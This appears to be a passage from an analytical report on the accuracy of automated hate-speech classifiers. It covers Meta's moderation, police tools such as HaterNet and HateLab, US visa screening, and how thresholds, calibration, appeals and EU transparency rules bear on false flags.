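In the last column, the model makes 261 errors instead of 300, or 13% fewer, yet it wrongly removes 41% more harmless posts. The full statement, quoted in Harrison Dupré (2026), *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, doesn't make clear which reading is correct. The figures are also averages over many kinds of violation, so the models could do worse than people on hateful conduct even if the figures are accurate.

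Some Meta employees dispute that the systems are ready. In a Guardian article published on 25 November 2026, they said the models often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay. They also said that some of the remaining teams have only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and that users find it harder to get a mistake corrected. These accounts come from a few insiders, some of whom may have watched colleagues lose their jobs, and include no error counts. But employees who handle complaints see individual failures that don't show up in an average.

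Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier ones covered about 80 languages. A system covers a language if it accepts text in that language, even if it classifies the text inaccurately. Perspective, for example, covers Turkish but did very poorly on Tonneau and colleagues' random sample of Turkish tweets.

A language model that misreads a reclaimed slur will probably misread it again if it also handles the appeal. Meta has promised that people will make the final decision when a user appeals the loss of an account, but it made no such promise for appeals about single posts.

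### The suspensions of 2026

Losing an account harms a user far more than losing a post. Several people and organisations wrongly lost their accounts in 2026, but most of the published cases were unrelated to hate speech.

*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells cases that the New York Times investigated. Camille Hanson ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers, and Meta flagged her accounts for deletion over alleged fraud. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and ruled out further review. Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took control of them. Meta replied that its older tools had made all five bans that the newspaper raised. If so, the cases show how badly automated bans and appeals can go wrong, but not that language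 models make more mistakes. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition for explanations of bans and human review of appeals.

During Brazil's presidential election in October, the campaign of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva accused Meta of restricting its posts and favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Meta blamed technical errors. The electoral court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally, and Meta replied with a list of 17 measures, including human review within two hours whenever its systems automatically restricted a campaign's advertising account. Wallace reports that prosecutors challenged Meta's explanation because the errors had varied by candidate. Lula won, and Bolsonaro's campaign later complained of unfair treatment as well.

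On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. A spokesman first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day, he explained that security systems had wrongly suspended the account after detecting an AI tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts. The suspension did not result from a classifier flagging the content of the coalition's posts. A Florida Senate candidate also faced restrictions that autumn, which Meta again attributed to errors in its systems.

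These restrictions applied to accounts, so they wouldn't necessarily lower a precision figure that Meta calculates from removed content. Meta hasn't published a separate precision figure for account bans. Its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews Meta's decisions, examined the bans in 2026 and had "due process concerns" about how Meta handles them, according to Bell's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (2026).

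## Hate-speech classifiers in policing and visa decisions

A false flag can lead a platform to delete an innocent user's post or close their account, but it can do much more harm if it leads police to open an investigation or an immigration officer to cancel a visa. *Hate is in the air! But where?*, a 2018 study in the journal *Crime Science*, proposed a classifier that would help police find hate speech. It uses only metadata, such as a tweet's length, when it appeared and how many people shared it, and not the tweet's text.

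### Hate speech without the words

The idea comes from criminology, which has long found that street crime clusters in certain places. The researchers treated each tweet and account as a small place and looked for features that the hateful ones shared.

In the three days after the London Bridge attack of 3 June 2017, researchers collected 200,880 tweets using the hashtags #LondonBridge, #PrayForLondon and #StopIslam. Judges classified the 35,433 distinct tweets among them. With duplicates included, 9,488 tweets (4.7%) counted as hate speech. The researchers defined hate speech broadly, including offences to "the collective sensitivity" as well as threats.

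They then trained two random forests, a method that averages the results of many decision trees. One used data about the account, such as whether it had a biography. The other used data about the tweet, mainly its length and number of retweets. The published counts imply that the training set was half hateful, with 6,638 tweets of each kind. The remaining tweets formed the test set, which was 1.5% hateful:

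| | Tweet-based model | Account-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets flagged | 2,453 | 1,772 |
| Hateful tweets missed | 397 | 1,078 |
| Neutral tweets flagged | 24,078 | 64,243 |
| Recall | 86% | 62% |
| False positive rate | 13% | 35% |
| Precision | 9% | 3% |

About ten of every eleven flags from the better model were false. The model's precision would fall to about 2% at the 0.29% prevalence of hate speech that Tonneau and colleagues estimated for Twitter.

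The study nevertheless reports an F1 of 0.92 for this model and compares it favourably with Davidson's 0.90. Both scores are weighted averages, and in this study's data neutral tweets carry 98.5% of the weight. A program that flagged nothing would have scored 0.98. *Hate is in the air! But where?*, a post on the blog of the study's publisher, BMC, turned the 0.92 into a claim that the model detects hate speech "with a 92% precision", ten times the true figure.

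The researchers also ran fivefold cross-validation to check that the results didn't depend on which tweets were in the training set. But each distinct tweet appeared 5.7 times on average, and the researchers don't mention keeping copies of a tweet in the same fold, so the same tweet may have been in both the training and test data. One of the trees labels a tweet hateful if it has between 6,907 and 8,138 retweets, appeared 262 minutes after the attack and is longer than 107 characters. This rule looks more like a description of one viral tweet than a pattern of hate speech, and it would be useless after the next attack. Even the 9% may therefore be too high.

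The researchers hoped to reduce the work of police and service providers who search Twitter for hate speech. The model could help with this, since an analyst who read only the 14% of test tweets it flagged would find 86% of the hateful ones. But a flag based on retweets and length gives the analyst no reason to think that a particular tweet is hateful. The researchers also caution against judging people by single posts, because posting one hateful message is different from spreading hatred systematically.

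### HaterNet and the Spanish police

By 2019, Spain's National Office Against Hate Crimes, part of the Interior Ministry, was using a classifier called HaterNet. Pereira-Kohatsu, Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues developed it with the office and describe it in *Detecting and Monitoring Hate Speech in Twitter* (2019).

The researchers began with two million tweets from 2017. Because usually fewer than 1% of tweets are hateful, they filtered the collection using lists of hateful words and insults. A tweet containing *feminazi* passed the filter, but *negro*, which is also the ordinary Spanish word for black, counted only if the tweet also contained an insult. Of the 8,710 tweets that passed, labellers read 6,000 and judged 26% of them hateful. The researchers then trained a neural network on the labelled tweets.

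The office told the researchers that it mainly wanted a small number of hateful tweets to analyse, so they raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. This increased precision from 63% to 78% but cut recall from 60% to 33%. On the labelled tweets, that means about 420 fewer false flags and 415 fewer correct ones. The researchers didn't consider the low recall a major problem, because Twitter supplied more than enough tweets.

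The precision of 78% applies to tweets that have passed the word filter, and the paper is inconsistent about whether new tweets go through it. The paper describes the filter in one passage as necessary only for preparing the training data, and in another as a step every new tweet has to pass before the network scores it. With the filter, HaterNet would flag about 970 of two million tweets like those in the original collection, and about 210 of the flags would be false, or roughly one per 9,500 harmless tweets. Without the filter, the network's false positive rate of 3.2% would produce about 64,000 false flags, and precision would be around 9% even if 1% of tweets were hateful. The estimate without the filter is probably too pessimistic, because ordinary tweets without slurs should be easier to classify.

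The filter also lowers recall, because hateful tweets without the listed words never reach the network. If 10,000 of the two million tweets were hateful, HaterNet with its filter would find fewer than 8% of them.

Police officers see the flagged tweets in a table, which they can sort by author or by score. Another screen shows a network of users, with a red dot for anyone who has sent a flagged tweet and a blue dot for anyone mentioned in one. According to the paper, the user with the most outgoing links could be seen as the one who "emits hate the most", and such patterns can trigger protection or surveillance measures.

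This screen labels people based on flags on their posts. A single flagged tweet is enough for a red dot, and even at 78% precision, more than one flag in five is wrong. Someone who quotes an insult to condemn it and names its target could appear as an attacker. An officer can correct this by moving the mouse over the link and reading the tweet, but has to make the effort.

By 2019, the office had used HaterNet to follow reactions to events such as International Women's Day and football matches. HaterNet's statistics also supported police units that asked Twitter to remove hate speech. The researchers mentioned using it to find evidence for prosecutions only as a future possibility. They gave no error rates for HaterNet in daily operation and did not report how often officers rejected its flags.

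La Marea's *Cajas negras, redes sociales y transparencia* (2021) quotes a researcher, Suárez, who objects that authorities use such systems on problems as uncertain as hate speech in the name of efficiency and technical objectivity, and that this leads to poorly controlled decisions. The objection applies more strongly to the network of users than to a chart of hateful words.

Two newer Spanish projects monitor hate speech. *Nota metodológica sistema FARO* explains how the Spanish Observatory on Racism and Xenophobia (OBERAXE) adapted a monitoring tool from the football league LALIGA. In March 2026, Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez announced HODIO, which OBERAXE will also run. HODIO will combine AI tools with expert review to measure the scale of hate speech on large platforms, according to Digital Watch's *Measuring hate's footprint* (2026).

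### HateLab and the problem of counting

British police have used a dashboard from HateLab, a Cardiff University research group led by the criminologist Matthew Williams. The dashboard shows hate speech on several platforms in real time. UKRI, the public body that funded the work, says in *Using artificial intelligence (AI) to tackle online hate* that HateLab developed the dashboard from 2017 and tested it with partners including the Welsh Government and the police's National Online Hate Crime Hub. Cardiff University reports that HateLab's tools became part of the hub's work. The company Nisien.ai now offers a successor called Hero.

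The dashboard mainly tracks where and when hate speech is rising, so that police can respond to tensions before or as they reach the streets. HateLab found that hate crimes in an area closely followed spikes in online hate there. The police hub, quoted in the Academy of Social Sciences' *Using AI to tackle online hate crime*, says the dashboard has "fundamentally changed" how it monitors hate speech during national events. The Academy also credits the research with faster responses and better support for victims. UKRI's *Tracking hate on social media* adds that the research improved police forces' operational decisions.

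These are good reasons to count hate speech, though they come from the project's developers, supporters and users. No error rate for police use of the dashboard appears to be public. An earlier classifier by Williams and a colleague had an F1 of 0.77 in its own test, but that score doesn't measure how the dashboard performs on live posts.

Such a dashboard can show a trend even if many of its flags are wrong. But a change in harmless posts can look like a rise in hate speech, as with the comments to members of Congress. If 0.3% of posts are hateful and a classifier has 80% recall, an increase in its false positive rate from 1% to 1.24% would add about as many flags as a doubling of hate speech. Such an increase is quite possible after a terrorist attack, when millions of people mention Muslims as they mourn, argue or defend their neighbours. Police could check for this by reading a random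 sample of flagged posts from before and after the event.

### Visa holders in the United States

In March 2025, the US State Department began an effort called "Catch and Revoke" to cancel the visas of foreigners who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students* (2025) reported that the effort included AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts. Officials said a single post could be grounds for revocation if it appeared to endorse the attack of 7 October 2023 and looked "pro-Hamas".

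The software therefore looks for something that overlaps with hate speech but isn't identical to it. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reports also mention searches for "antisemitic activity". A post that calls for killing Jews would probably meet every definition, while a post that condemns the bombing of Gaza doesn't attack anyone for a group characteristic such as religion. Whether a flag on the second post is a false positive depends on what the government is looking for, which it hasn't defined precisely.

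A senior official told Axios that it would be "negligent" to ignore public information about visa applicants and that AI was one of the resources now available. The secretary of state also has legal authority to revoke visas from foreigners he considers a threat. Officials couldn't read tens of thousands of accounts closely without some way of choosing where to start. That is a reason to sort accounts with software, but it isn't evidence that the software is accurate, and the government doesn't appear to have published an error rate. Abed Ayoub, the head of the American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee, called the technology "faulty" but didn't give figures either.

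People take part in the decisions. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens* summarizes a complaint alleging that a "Tiger Team" of Department of Homeland Security analysts compiled records on speakers the government disliked. It isn't publicly known which of the software's results these analysts saw or how many flags they rejected.

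Three labour unions filed the complaint in October 2025. They argue that the surveillance targets viewpoints and silences citizens as well as noncitizens, according to EFF's *United Auto Workers v. U.S. Department of State* (2025). On 1 October 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the suit, as EFF announced the next day. The ruling allows the unions to continue but doesn't establish that their account of the software is correct.

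Two other courts have ruled against the government's deportation policy. In 2025, a judge in Boston found that the government had violated the Constitution by targeting noncitizens solely for supporting Palestinians and criticizing Israel. Briefing in the appeal was still under way on 29 October 2026, when the court received the *Government's Response and Reply* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). In California, Judge Noël Wise struck down parts of the provisions behind the policy on 28 August 2026, in a case brought for Stanford's student newspaper. *Trump cannot deport students for criticizing Israel, judge rules* (Free Speech Center, 2026), the Associated Press report on the ruling, doesn't mention AI.

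Wise's reasoning still matters for classifiers. She found that noncitizens had to guess which opinions conflicted with US foreign policy, and called this "an incomprehensible standard". If people can't tell what the rule forbids, labellers can't reliably mark posts as violations, so nobody can measure a false positive rate. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help if the posts it is meant to find are protected by law.

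The government has done better in cases about visa applicants. A federal court dismissed a challenge to the rule that applicants must list their social media accounts, citing the wide discretion of Congress and the president over immigration (*Memorandum Opinion*, 2023). The rule covers an estimated 14.7 million applicants a year, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute, Brennan Center React to Court Ruling*. Opponents of social media checks on student applicants lost again in court in 2025, according to Inside Higher Ed.

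False flags can also affect people whom the software never flags, because someone who doesn't know the rule or the software's error rate has good reason to avoid some speech that the rule allows. Noncitizens at the Stanford newspaper quit, turned down assignments or asked it to remove their articles. Femia (2026), in *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*, argues that the surveillance makes people choose between speaking freely and protecting their immigration status.

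### From posts to people

An error rate that looks tiny for one post can be large for a person, because a person writes many posts. If a classifier has a false positive rate $f$ and its errors are independent, the chance that someone with $n$ harmless posts gets at least one false flag is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

| False positive rate | 100 posts | 1,000 posts | 10,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
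| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

At the 13% false-positive rate of the tweet-based model from the *Crime Science* study, a person who posted five harmless tweets would have an even chance of having at least one flagged. HaterNet, with its word filter, would have a rate close to the 0.01% row in the table.

Suppose an agency screens 50,000 visa holders who have each written 1,000 posts, and 100 of these people have posted something that breaks its rule. With a false positive rate of 0.01% per post, far lower than almost any rate measured for the detectors above, the software would flag about 4,750 of the others. Even if it found all 100 violators, 98% of the people it flagged would not have broken the rule.

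Requiring several flags before examining anyone protects innocent people less than it seems to, because a classifier's errors are not independent. If they were, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, 63% of people with 1,000 harmless posts would get at least one false flag, but only 0.4% would get five or more. In practice, people return to the same topics and expressions. A classifier that wrongly flags a Hausa greeting will flag it each time a person uses it, and one that flags reporting on Hamas as support for it will keep flagging the same reporter. The unequal error rates between dialects and groups also concentrate false flags on the same people.

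Suppose the average rate is still 0.1%, but nine people in ten have a rate of 0.05% and the tenth has a rate of 0.55%:

| People with 1,000 harmless posts | Same rate for everyone | Unequal rates |
|---|---|---|
| At least one false flag | 63% | 45% |
| At least five false flags | 0.4% | 6.4% |

When false flags cluster on certain people, fewer people get any, but many more get several. Among 50,000 people, about 3,200 would reach five false flags, compared with about 180 without clustering, and nearly all of them would be in the tenth of people most prone to false flags. An officer would see five flags as a pattern of behaviour, though the pattern may be in the classifier's mistakes. Running the same classifier again wouldn't help, because it would normally make the same mistakes.

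If a classifier misreads a viral post, it may also flag everyone who shares it, and a network like HaterNet's could then show a group of strangers as a community spreading hate.

How much a classifier's errors matter depends on how the authority uses its output. If the authority is counting hate speech, the total error needs to be stable, but nobody needs to know who wrote the posts. If it is queuing material for human review, as in the Antwerp researchers' proposal for sorting documents on seized drives, false flags waste reviewers' time. To act against a person, an authority needs to know whether that person's own posts broke a rule, which neither the classifier's average precision nor the number of flags can establish.

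### Whether reviewers correct the software

Authorities usually respond that humans review the flags. In the visa example, reviewers who cleared 95% of the wrongly flagged people would uphold the flags on about 240 of them, more than twice the number of real violators. If reviewers cleared only 80%, they would uphold about 950 wrong flags.

Reviewers can correct software errors. In the spring of 2020, YouTube reinstated videos after 49% of the appeals against its removals, most of which were automated. Those reviewers had a reason to suspect a mistake because the user had appealed. A score of 0.9 at the top of a police table instead suggests to the reviewer that the flagged material is incriminating.

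The closest evidence from policing is a 2019 report by Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex, who observed six trials of live facial recognition by London's Metropolitan Police. The software produced 42 matches that the researchers could assess. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and accepted 26. They lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed that 14 of the 22 were the wrong person. If all 16 rejected matches were also wrong, the officers had caught about half of the known errors. The numbers are small, and judging a face in a crowd differs from reading a post, so the result only suggests that human review can remove many false flags and still leave most of the resulting actions mistaken.

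Reviewers of posts have a harder task in one respect, because they may never find out that they wrongly agreed with the software. Police who stop the wrong person can quickly discover the mistake by checking the person's identity, but no document shows whether a student's post endorsed an attack or tried to explain it.

An authority could measure how far its reviewers defer to the classifier's scores by mixing unflagged posts into the queue, giving some of them high scores, and comparing the verdicts with those of reviewers who see no scores. None of the authorities using these tools appears to have published such a test.

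## What error rates are tolerable, and what EU and UK rules require

The tolerable error rate for a hate-speech classifier depends on how it is used. A wrong flag does little harm if it lowers a post's ranking for a day, but a great deal if it leads to a student losing a visa. In decision theory, the harm of each kind of mistake determines how sure a platform or an authority should be before it acts.

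### The cost rule

Let $p$ be the probability that a particular post is hateful, $C_{FP}$ the cost of acting on a harmless post, and $C_{FN}$ the cost of leaving a hateful one alone. Acting on the post costs $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ on average, and leaving it alone costs $p\,C_{FN}$. Acting is the better choice only if

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

The probability threshold for removing a post depends only on how bad a wrongful removal is compared with a missed hateful post. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. William Blackstone, an English jurist, wrote in the 1760s that it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If, by the same ratio, a wrongful removal is ten times as bad as a missed hateful post, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

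Someone could instead read Blackstone's ratio as a limit on the number of errors, with one false flag allowed for every ten misses. That is a much weaker rule. On a platform with 10,000 hateful posts, a classifier with 10% recall misses 9,000 of them, so it could wrongly flag 900 harmless posts and still comply. Its precision would be 53%. A classifier with worse recall could wrongly flag even more.

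The cost rule sets the same threshold whatever the prevalence, but the threshold is harder to reach when hateful posts are rare. If 0.29% of posts are hateful, as Tonneau and colleagues estimated for Twitter, the odds that a random post is hateful are 1 to 344. Raising those odds to 10 to 1 would require features about 3,400 times as common in hateful posts as in harmless ones. A flag from the hypothetical classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate is only 18 times as common in hateful posts.

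The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out the relative weight a threshold gives to each error. Meta's usual threshold of 80% for hiding a hostile comment makes sense if hiding a harmless comment is four times as bad as missing a hostile one. The 25% threshold it used for the Palestinian territories in October 2023 makes sense if missing a hostile comment is three times as bad as hiding a harmless one. If Meta's scores were accurate probabilities, it had changed the relative weight of the two errors by a factor of twelve.

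### Why a good average can hide bad removals

The cost rule applies to each post separately. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts and is 95% sure that each of 900 is hate speech, but only 60% sure about each of the other 100. On average, 40 of those 100 removals are wrong. If a wrongful removal is ten times as bad as a miss, removing those 100 posts does 400 units of harm to prevent 60. Across all 1,000 posts, an average of 85 removals are wrong, so precision is 91.5%. That would satisfy Blackstone's ratio if it applied to the whole batch.

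Economists would call 91.5% the average precision of the removals and 60% the marginal precision, which is the precision of the last posts added. (Average precision here is not the area under a precision-recall curve.) To check whether its threshold is too low, a platform has to look at the posts just above it, where the marginal precision should be at least the cost rule's threshold.

An average across all of a platform's rules, like the 91% Meta reports for Facebook, can hide poor precision for hate speech in the same way.

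### Checking that a score of 0.9 means 90%

A platform can apply the cost rule only if its classifier's scores are calibrated, meaning about 90% of the posts scoring 0.9 are hateful, about 60% of those scoring 0.6, and so on. Many classifiers rank posts well but give badly calibrated scores, especially when hate speech was more common in the training data than on the platform.

To check calibration, the platform samples live posts at random from each narrow band of scores, has people label them, and compares the share that are hateful with the score. It can then replace each score with the share it found, usually after fitting a smooth curve or a step function that never decreases. Recalibration doesn't improve the ranking of posts, so it can't fix a poor classifier, but it does show when no score justifies removal.

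The check needs many labels. If 91 of 100 posts in a band turn out to be hateful, a standard 95% interval for the true share runs from about 84% to 95%. Those limits correspond to about 5 and 20 hateful posts for every non-hateful one, so 100 labels are too few to show whether the band meets Blackstone's standard. The platform also has to repeat the check when events change what people write about.

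A classifier's scores can be accurate on average but overestimate how often posts in one dialect are hateful. Suppose 1,000 posts all score 0.92, with 900 in white-aligned English and 100 in African American English. If 95% of the posts in white-aligned English and 65% of those in African American English are hateful, the overall share is 92% and the scores look perfectly calibrated. But a platform with a removal threshold of 0.91 would remove all 100 posts in African American English, 35 of them wrongly. Labelling a separate sample for each dialect would reveal the problem, provided the labellers understand the dialects.

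### What each mistake costs, and who pays

A missed hateful post can frighten or humiliate the people it attacks, and some of them stop posting or leave the platform. It can also encourage violence. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook predicted attacks on refugees in German towns where more people used social media. The relationship disappeared during major internet and Facebook outages. This is good evidence that online hate can do physical harm, but the study measured the effect of many posts together, and the expected harm of any one post is much smaller.

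A user whose post is wrongly removed loses the chance to speak, sometimes at the only moment when it mattered. Losing an account can also destroy a business, as it did for some of the people Meta banned in 2026. Other users may take a removal as proof that the person who wrote the post is a bigot, and people who see harmless posts disappear may avoid the subject themselves. Missed hate speech and false flags often harm the same people, such as users who quote abuse they have received.

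A missed hateful post does more harm when more people see it, so one threshold for every post is rarely right. A platform could require less certainty to limit a post that is spreading quickly than to delete one that nobody has read. But wrongly limiting a popular post also cuts its author off from more people, so the threshold should fall as the audience grows only if the harm of a miss grows faster than the harm of a false flag.

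In *How do you feel?* (2023), Philippe Lammerts and colleagues tried to measure how users weigh these outcomes. They asked 160 people to rate a hate-speech detector's correct decisions, its incorrect decisions, and cases where it passed the post to a human moderator instead of deciding. The scale was unbounded, so a participant who found one mistake three times as bad as another could give it a number three times as large, which a five-point scale doesn't allow.

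Lammerts and colleagues then used such ratings to decide which posts the machine should leave to a person. As an invented example, suppose users value a correct removal at +30, a wrongful one at −60 and a handover to a moderator at −5. If $p$ is the probability that removal is correct, the machine should remove a post itself only if $30p - 60(1-p) > -5$, or when $p$ is above about 61%. The researchers also found that choosing a classifier by its total value to users can be better than choosing the most accurate one.

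However, the participants rated the mistakes as onlookers. Someone whose account is at stake, or whose family is attacked in a post, might rate them very differently, and an average over 160 people can't settle whose rating should count.

*Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media* (Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues, 2024) suggests that many people set a high bar for removal. In two experiments with 5,130 and 3,734 participants, demand for moderation was limited even for toxic posts, though it varied with the severity of the post and the group it attacked. The experiments measured what people wanted done about toxic posts, not how many mistakes they would accept in order to catch them. Still, the results give platforms a reason to set different thresholds for insults and threats.

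Legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues in *Governing Online Speech* (2021) that platforms are certain to make some mistakes at their scale. A platform therefore has to decide in advance which kind of mistake it prefers for each type of content, and should be open about its decision. Judging moderation by one outrageous removal, or one outrageous post left up, ignores the fact that some mistakes are unavoidable.

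Her argument is strongest when the classifier and the number of moderators are fixed. But a platform could use it to excuse mistakes that a better classifier or more staff would have prevented. A user whose harmless post is removed can also reasonably ask for a correction, even if the platform chose its error rates sensibly.

### From lower ranking to a report to the police

A platform that can respond in several ways needs a different threshold for each. The cost ratios in this table are illustrative, and readers who disagree with them can put their own into the formula:

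| Action | Harm of a wrongful action, relative to a miss | Certainty needed | Most wrongful actions allowed at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower ranking | 1 | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| Hiding | 3 | 75% | 1 in 4 |
| Removal | 10 | 91% | 1 in 11 |
| Account ban | 100 | 99% | 1 in 101 |
| Referral to police | 1,000 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,001 |

At each step, a "miss" means stopping at the milder action. If a platform removes a hateful post but leaves the account open, the only harm it fails to prevent is what the owner does afterwards. Each harsher step therefore often prevents less harm than the one before and does more harm if it is a mistake.

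Testers could not show that any ordinary hate-speech classifier meets the last two thresholds. To be 95% confident that fewer than one flag in 1,000 is wrong, they would have to check about 3,000 flags without finding a mistake. They would also need labels that people agree on. A ban or a referral therefore needs evidence beyond the classifier's score, such as a person's reading of the post in context. Bans based on repeated flags also put people who post a lot at greater risk, because they accumulate more false flags.

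A referral can be justified at much lower certainty if the possible harm is great enough. If a wrongful referral does 1,000 units of harm and ignoring a real plan to kill someone does 10,000, the threshold for referral falls to 9%. That is a good reason for a moderator to read every apparent death threat immediately, but it doesn't justify referring ordinary insults.

Even a correct flag on a post can lead police to the wrong person. Internet Policy Review's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* reports that prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations in 2024 because the people referred to them had done nothing wrong. Hijackers had used their social media accounts to post child abuse material, which automated detection then flagged. A prosecutor had to read each case before dropping it. The same could happen with hate speech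 if someone used a stolen account to post a racist threat.

### How appeals and reviewers change the threshold

A good appeals process reduces the harm from false flags, but only if people use it. Suppose a permanent wrongful removal does 10 units of harm, one that the platform soon reverses does 1, and a miss does 1. If half of the wrongly flagged users appeal and 90% of them succeed, the average harm from a false flag falls from 10 to about 6, and the threshold for removal falls from 91% to 86%. If only 3% appeal, the threshold barely changes, even if all of them succeed. Uploaders appealed 2.9% of YouTube's removals in the spring of 2020, though those removals include videos whose uploaders knew they broke the rules.

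Appeals reverse many moderation decisions. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, lets users challenge these decisions, and platforms reversed almost 50 million of them in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). That was 30% of 165 million internal appeals, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights*. Users can also take disputes to independent bodies, which overturned the platform's decision in 52% of resolved disputes, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*.

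These shares cover all kinds of content. People can also appeal against a platform's refusal to remove something, so a reversal doesn't always correct a false flag. As at YouTube, people who appeal are probably more likely than others to be right.

A platform can also have a person review a post before acting on it. Suppose a miss counts as a loss of 1 unit, a wrongful removal as 10 and a review as 0.2, and the reviewer is always right. If $p$ is the probability that a post is hate speech, the expected loss is $p$ for leaving it up and $10(1-p)$ for removing it automatically. Review has the lowest expected loss when $p$ is between 20% and 98%, so the platform should leave up posts below that range and automatically remove only those above it. Without reviewers, the threshold for automatic removal would be 91%.

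If reviewers catch all hate speech but also uphold 20% of the false flags, a review costs $0.2 + 2(1-p)$ on average and is worthwhile only when $p$ is between 73% and 97.5%. Below 73%, the platform does less harm by leaving the post up than by sending it to a reviewer who trusts the software too much. A busy platform also has to account for how each review delays other posts in the queue.

### What the EU makes platforms report

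Article 15(1)(e) of the DSA requires online services to publish indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error of their automated moderation. Small companies are mostly exempt. For years, services could define these indicators themselves. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template, and services had to start collecting data for it on 1 July 2025.

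The template requires accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content. Platforms must use a separate row for each type of moderation system, such as each classifier. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also break the figures down by the EU's 24 official languages. The false positive rate is optional and appears in a list of further indicators that a platform may discuss in a free-text field.

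The template sets no minimum for any of these scores, and neither its accuracy table nor its appeals table is divided by type of harm. In the accuracy table, a platform with a dedicated hate-speech classifier should report that classifier in a separate row, but a platform that uses a general model for all its rules can report a single set of scores. Other parts of the template have a category for hate speech, so readers can find out how many posts a platform removed as hate speech on its own initiative, but not what share of those removals was wrong.

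The instructions are also unclear about recall. Calculating it requires an estimate of the violations that the system didn't find. If a platform counted only "automatically removed content", the phrase used in the instructions, there would be no misses and recall would always be 100%. Platforms have to explain their method in the free-text field, which allows several interpretations.

In the same field, platforms should, where possible, describe how error rates vary between groups such as "demographic categories". They must also give some measure of how much violating content users see, such as its share of all views. Together with precision and recall, a measure of prevalence could help outsiders estimate the false positive rate, if all three covered the same kind of content and prevalence was counted in posts instead of views.

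### What the first harmonised reports show

The first reports in the new format covered July to December 2025 and were due at the end of February 2026. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) said that people could now easily compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms. Error rates are harder to compare. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the overall scores that eight large platforms reported. None of these scores is specific to hate speech.

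The three scores can be checked against each other. If they come from the same set of posts, they also reveal what share $\pi$ of that set broke the rules. A set's errors are its misses, $\pi(1-r)$, and its false flags, $\pi r(1-P)/P$, where $r$ is recall and $P$ is precision. They must add up to one minus the accuracy $A$, so

$$\pi = \frac{1-A}{(1-r) + r(1-P)/P}$$

The last column of the table gives the result of this calculation:

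| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | at most 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | at most 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
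| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |

Snapchat's figures can't all come from the same set of posts. Its precision and recall imply about 5 misses and 6 false flags for every 95 correct flags. Accuracy would then be at least about 90%, since any harmless posts the software correctly left alone would only raise it, but Snapchat reported 84%. Its figures may be averages over several systems. The same may be true of other platforms, which would make the last column unreliable for them too.

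If the calculation is roughly right, the platforms measured recall on very different sets of posts. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, which reported the three lowest recalls, seem to have used sets in which violations were about as rare as on a real platform. TikTok, X and Pinterest seem to have used sets made up mostly of violations. Those may be violations that somebody had already found, in which case a recall of 94% or 99% doesn't account for the ones nobody noticed. The large gap between YouTube's recall and X's may therefore come mainly from how each platform measured it.

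YouTube's automated systems apparently found 3 in every 2,000 violations. Their accuracy was 98.9%, the same as a program that removed nothing would have had. For advertisements, YouTube reported a recall of almost 100%.

Facebook reported that it took about 172 million measures in the EU in those six months on its own initiative under its terms of service. A 4% error rate would mean nearly 7 million mistakes, but the 96% precision covers only automated decisions, and people made some of these. Facebook's 96% is also higher than the 91% precision that Meta reports worldwide for all its removals.

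The breakdown by language is incomplete. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, while X covered seven and Pinterest none. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube divided their scores by country instead, so a figure for Belgium can't show whether a classifier is worse in Dutch than in French. The count of moderation decisions is also unreliable. YouTube reported taking 30 million measures on its own initiative under its terms of service, excluding advertisements, but the EU's public database of individual decisions held only 170,000.

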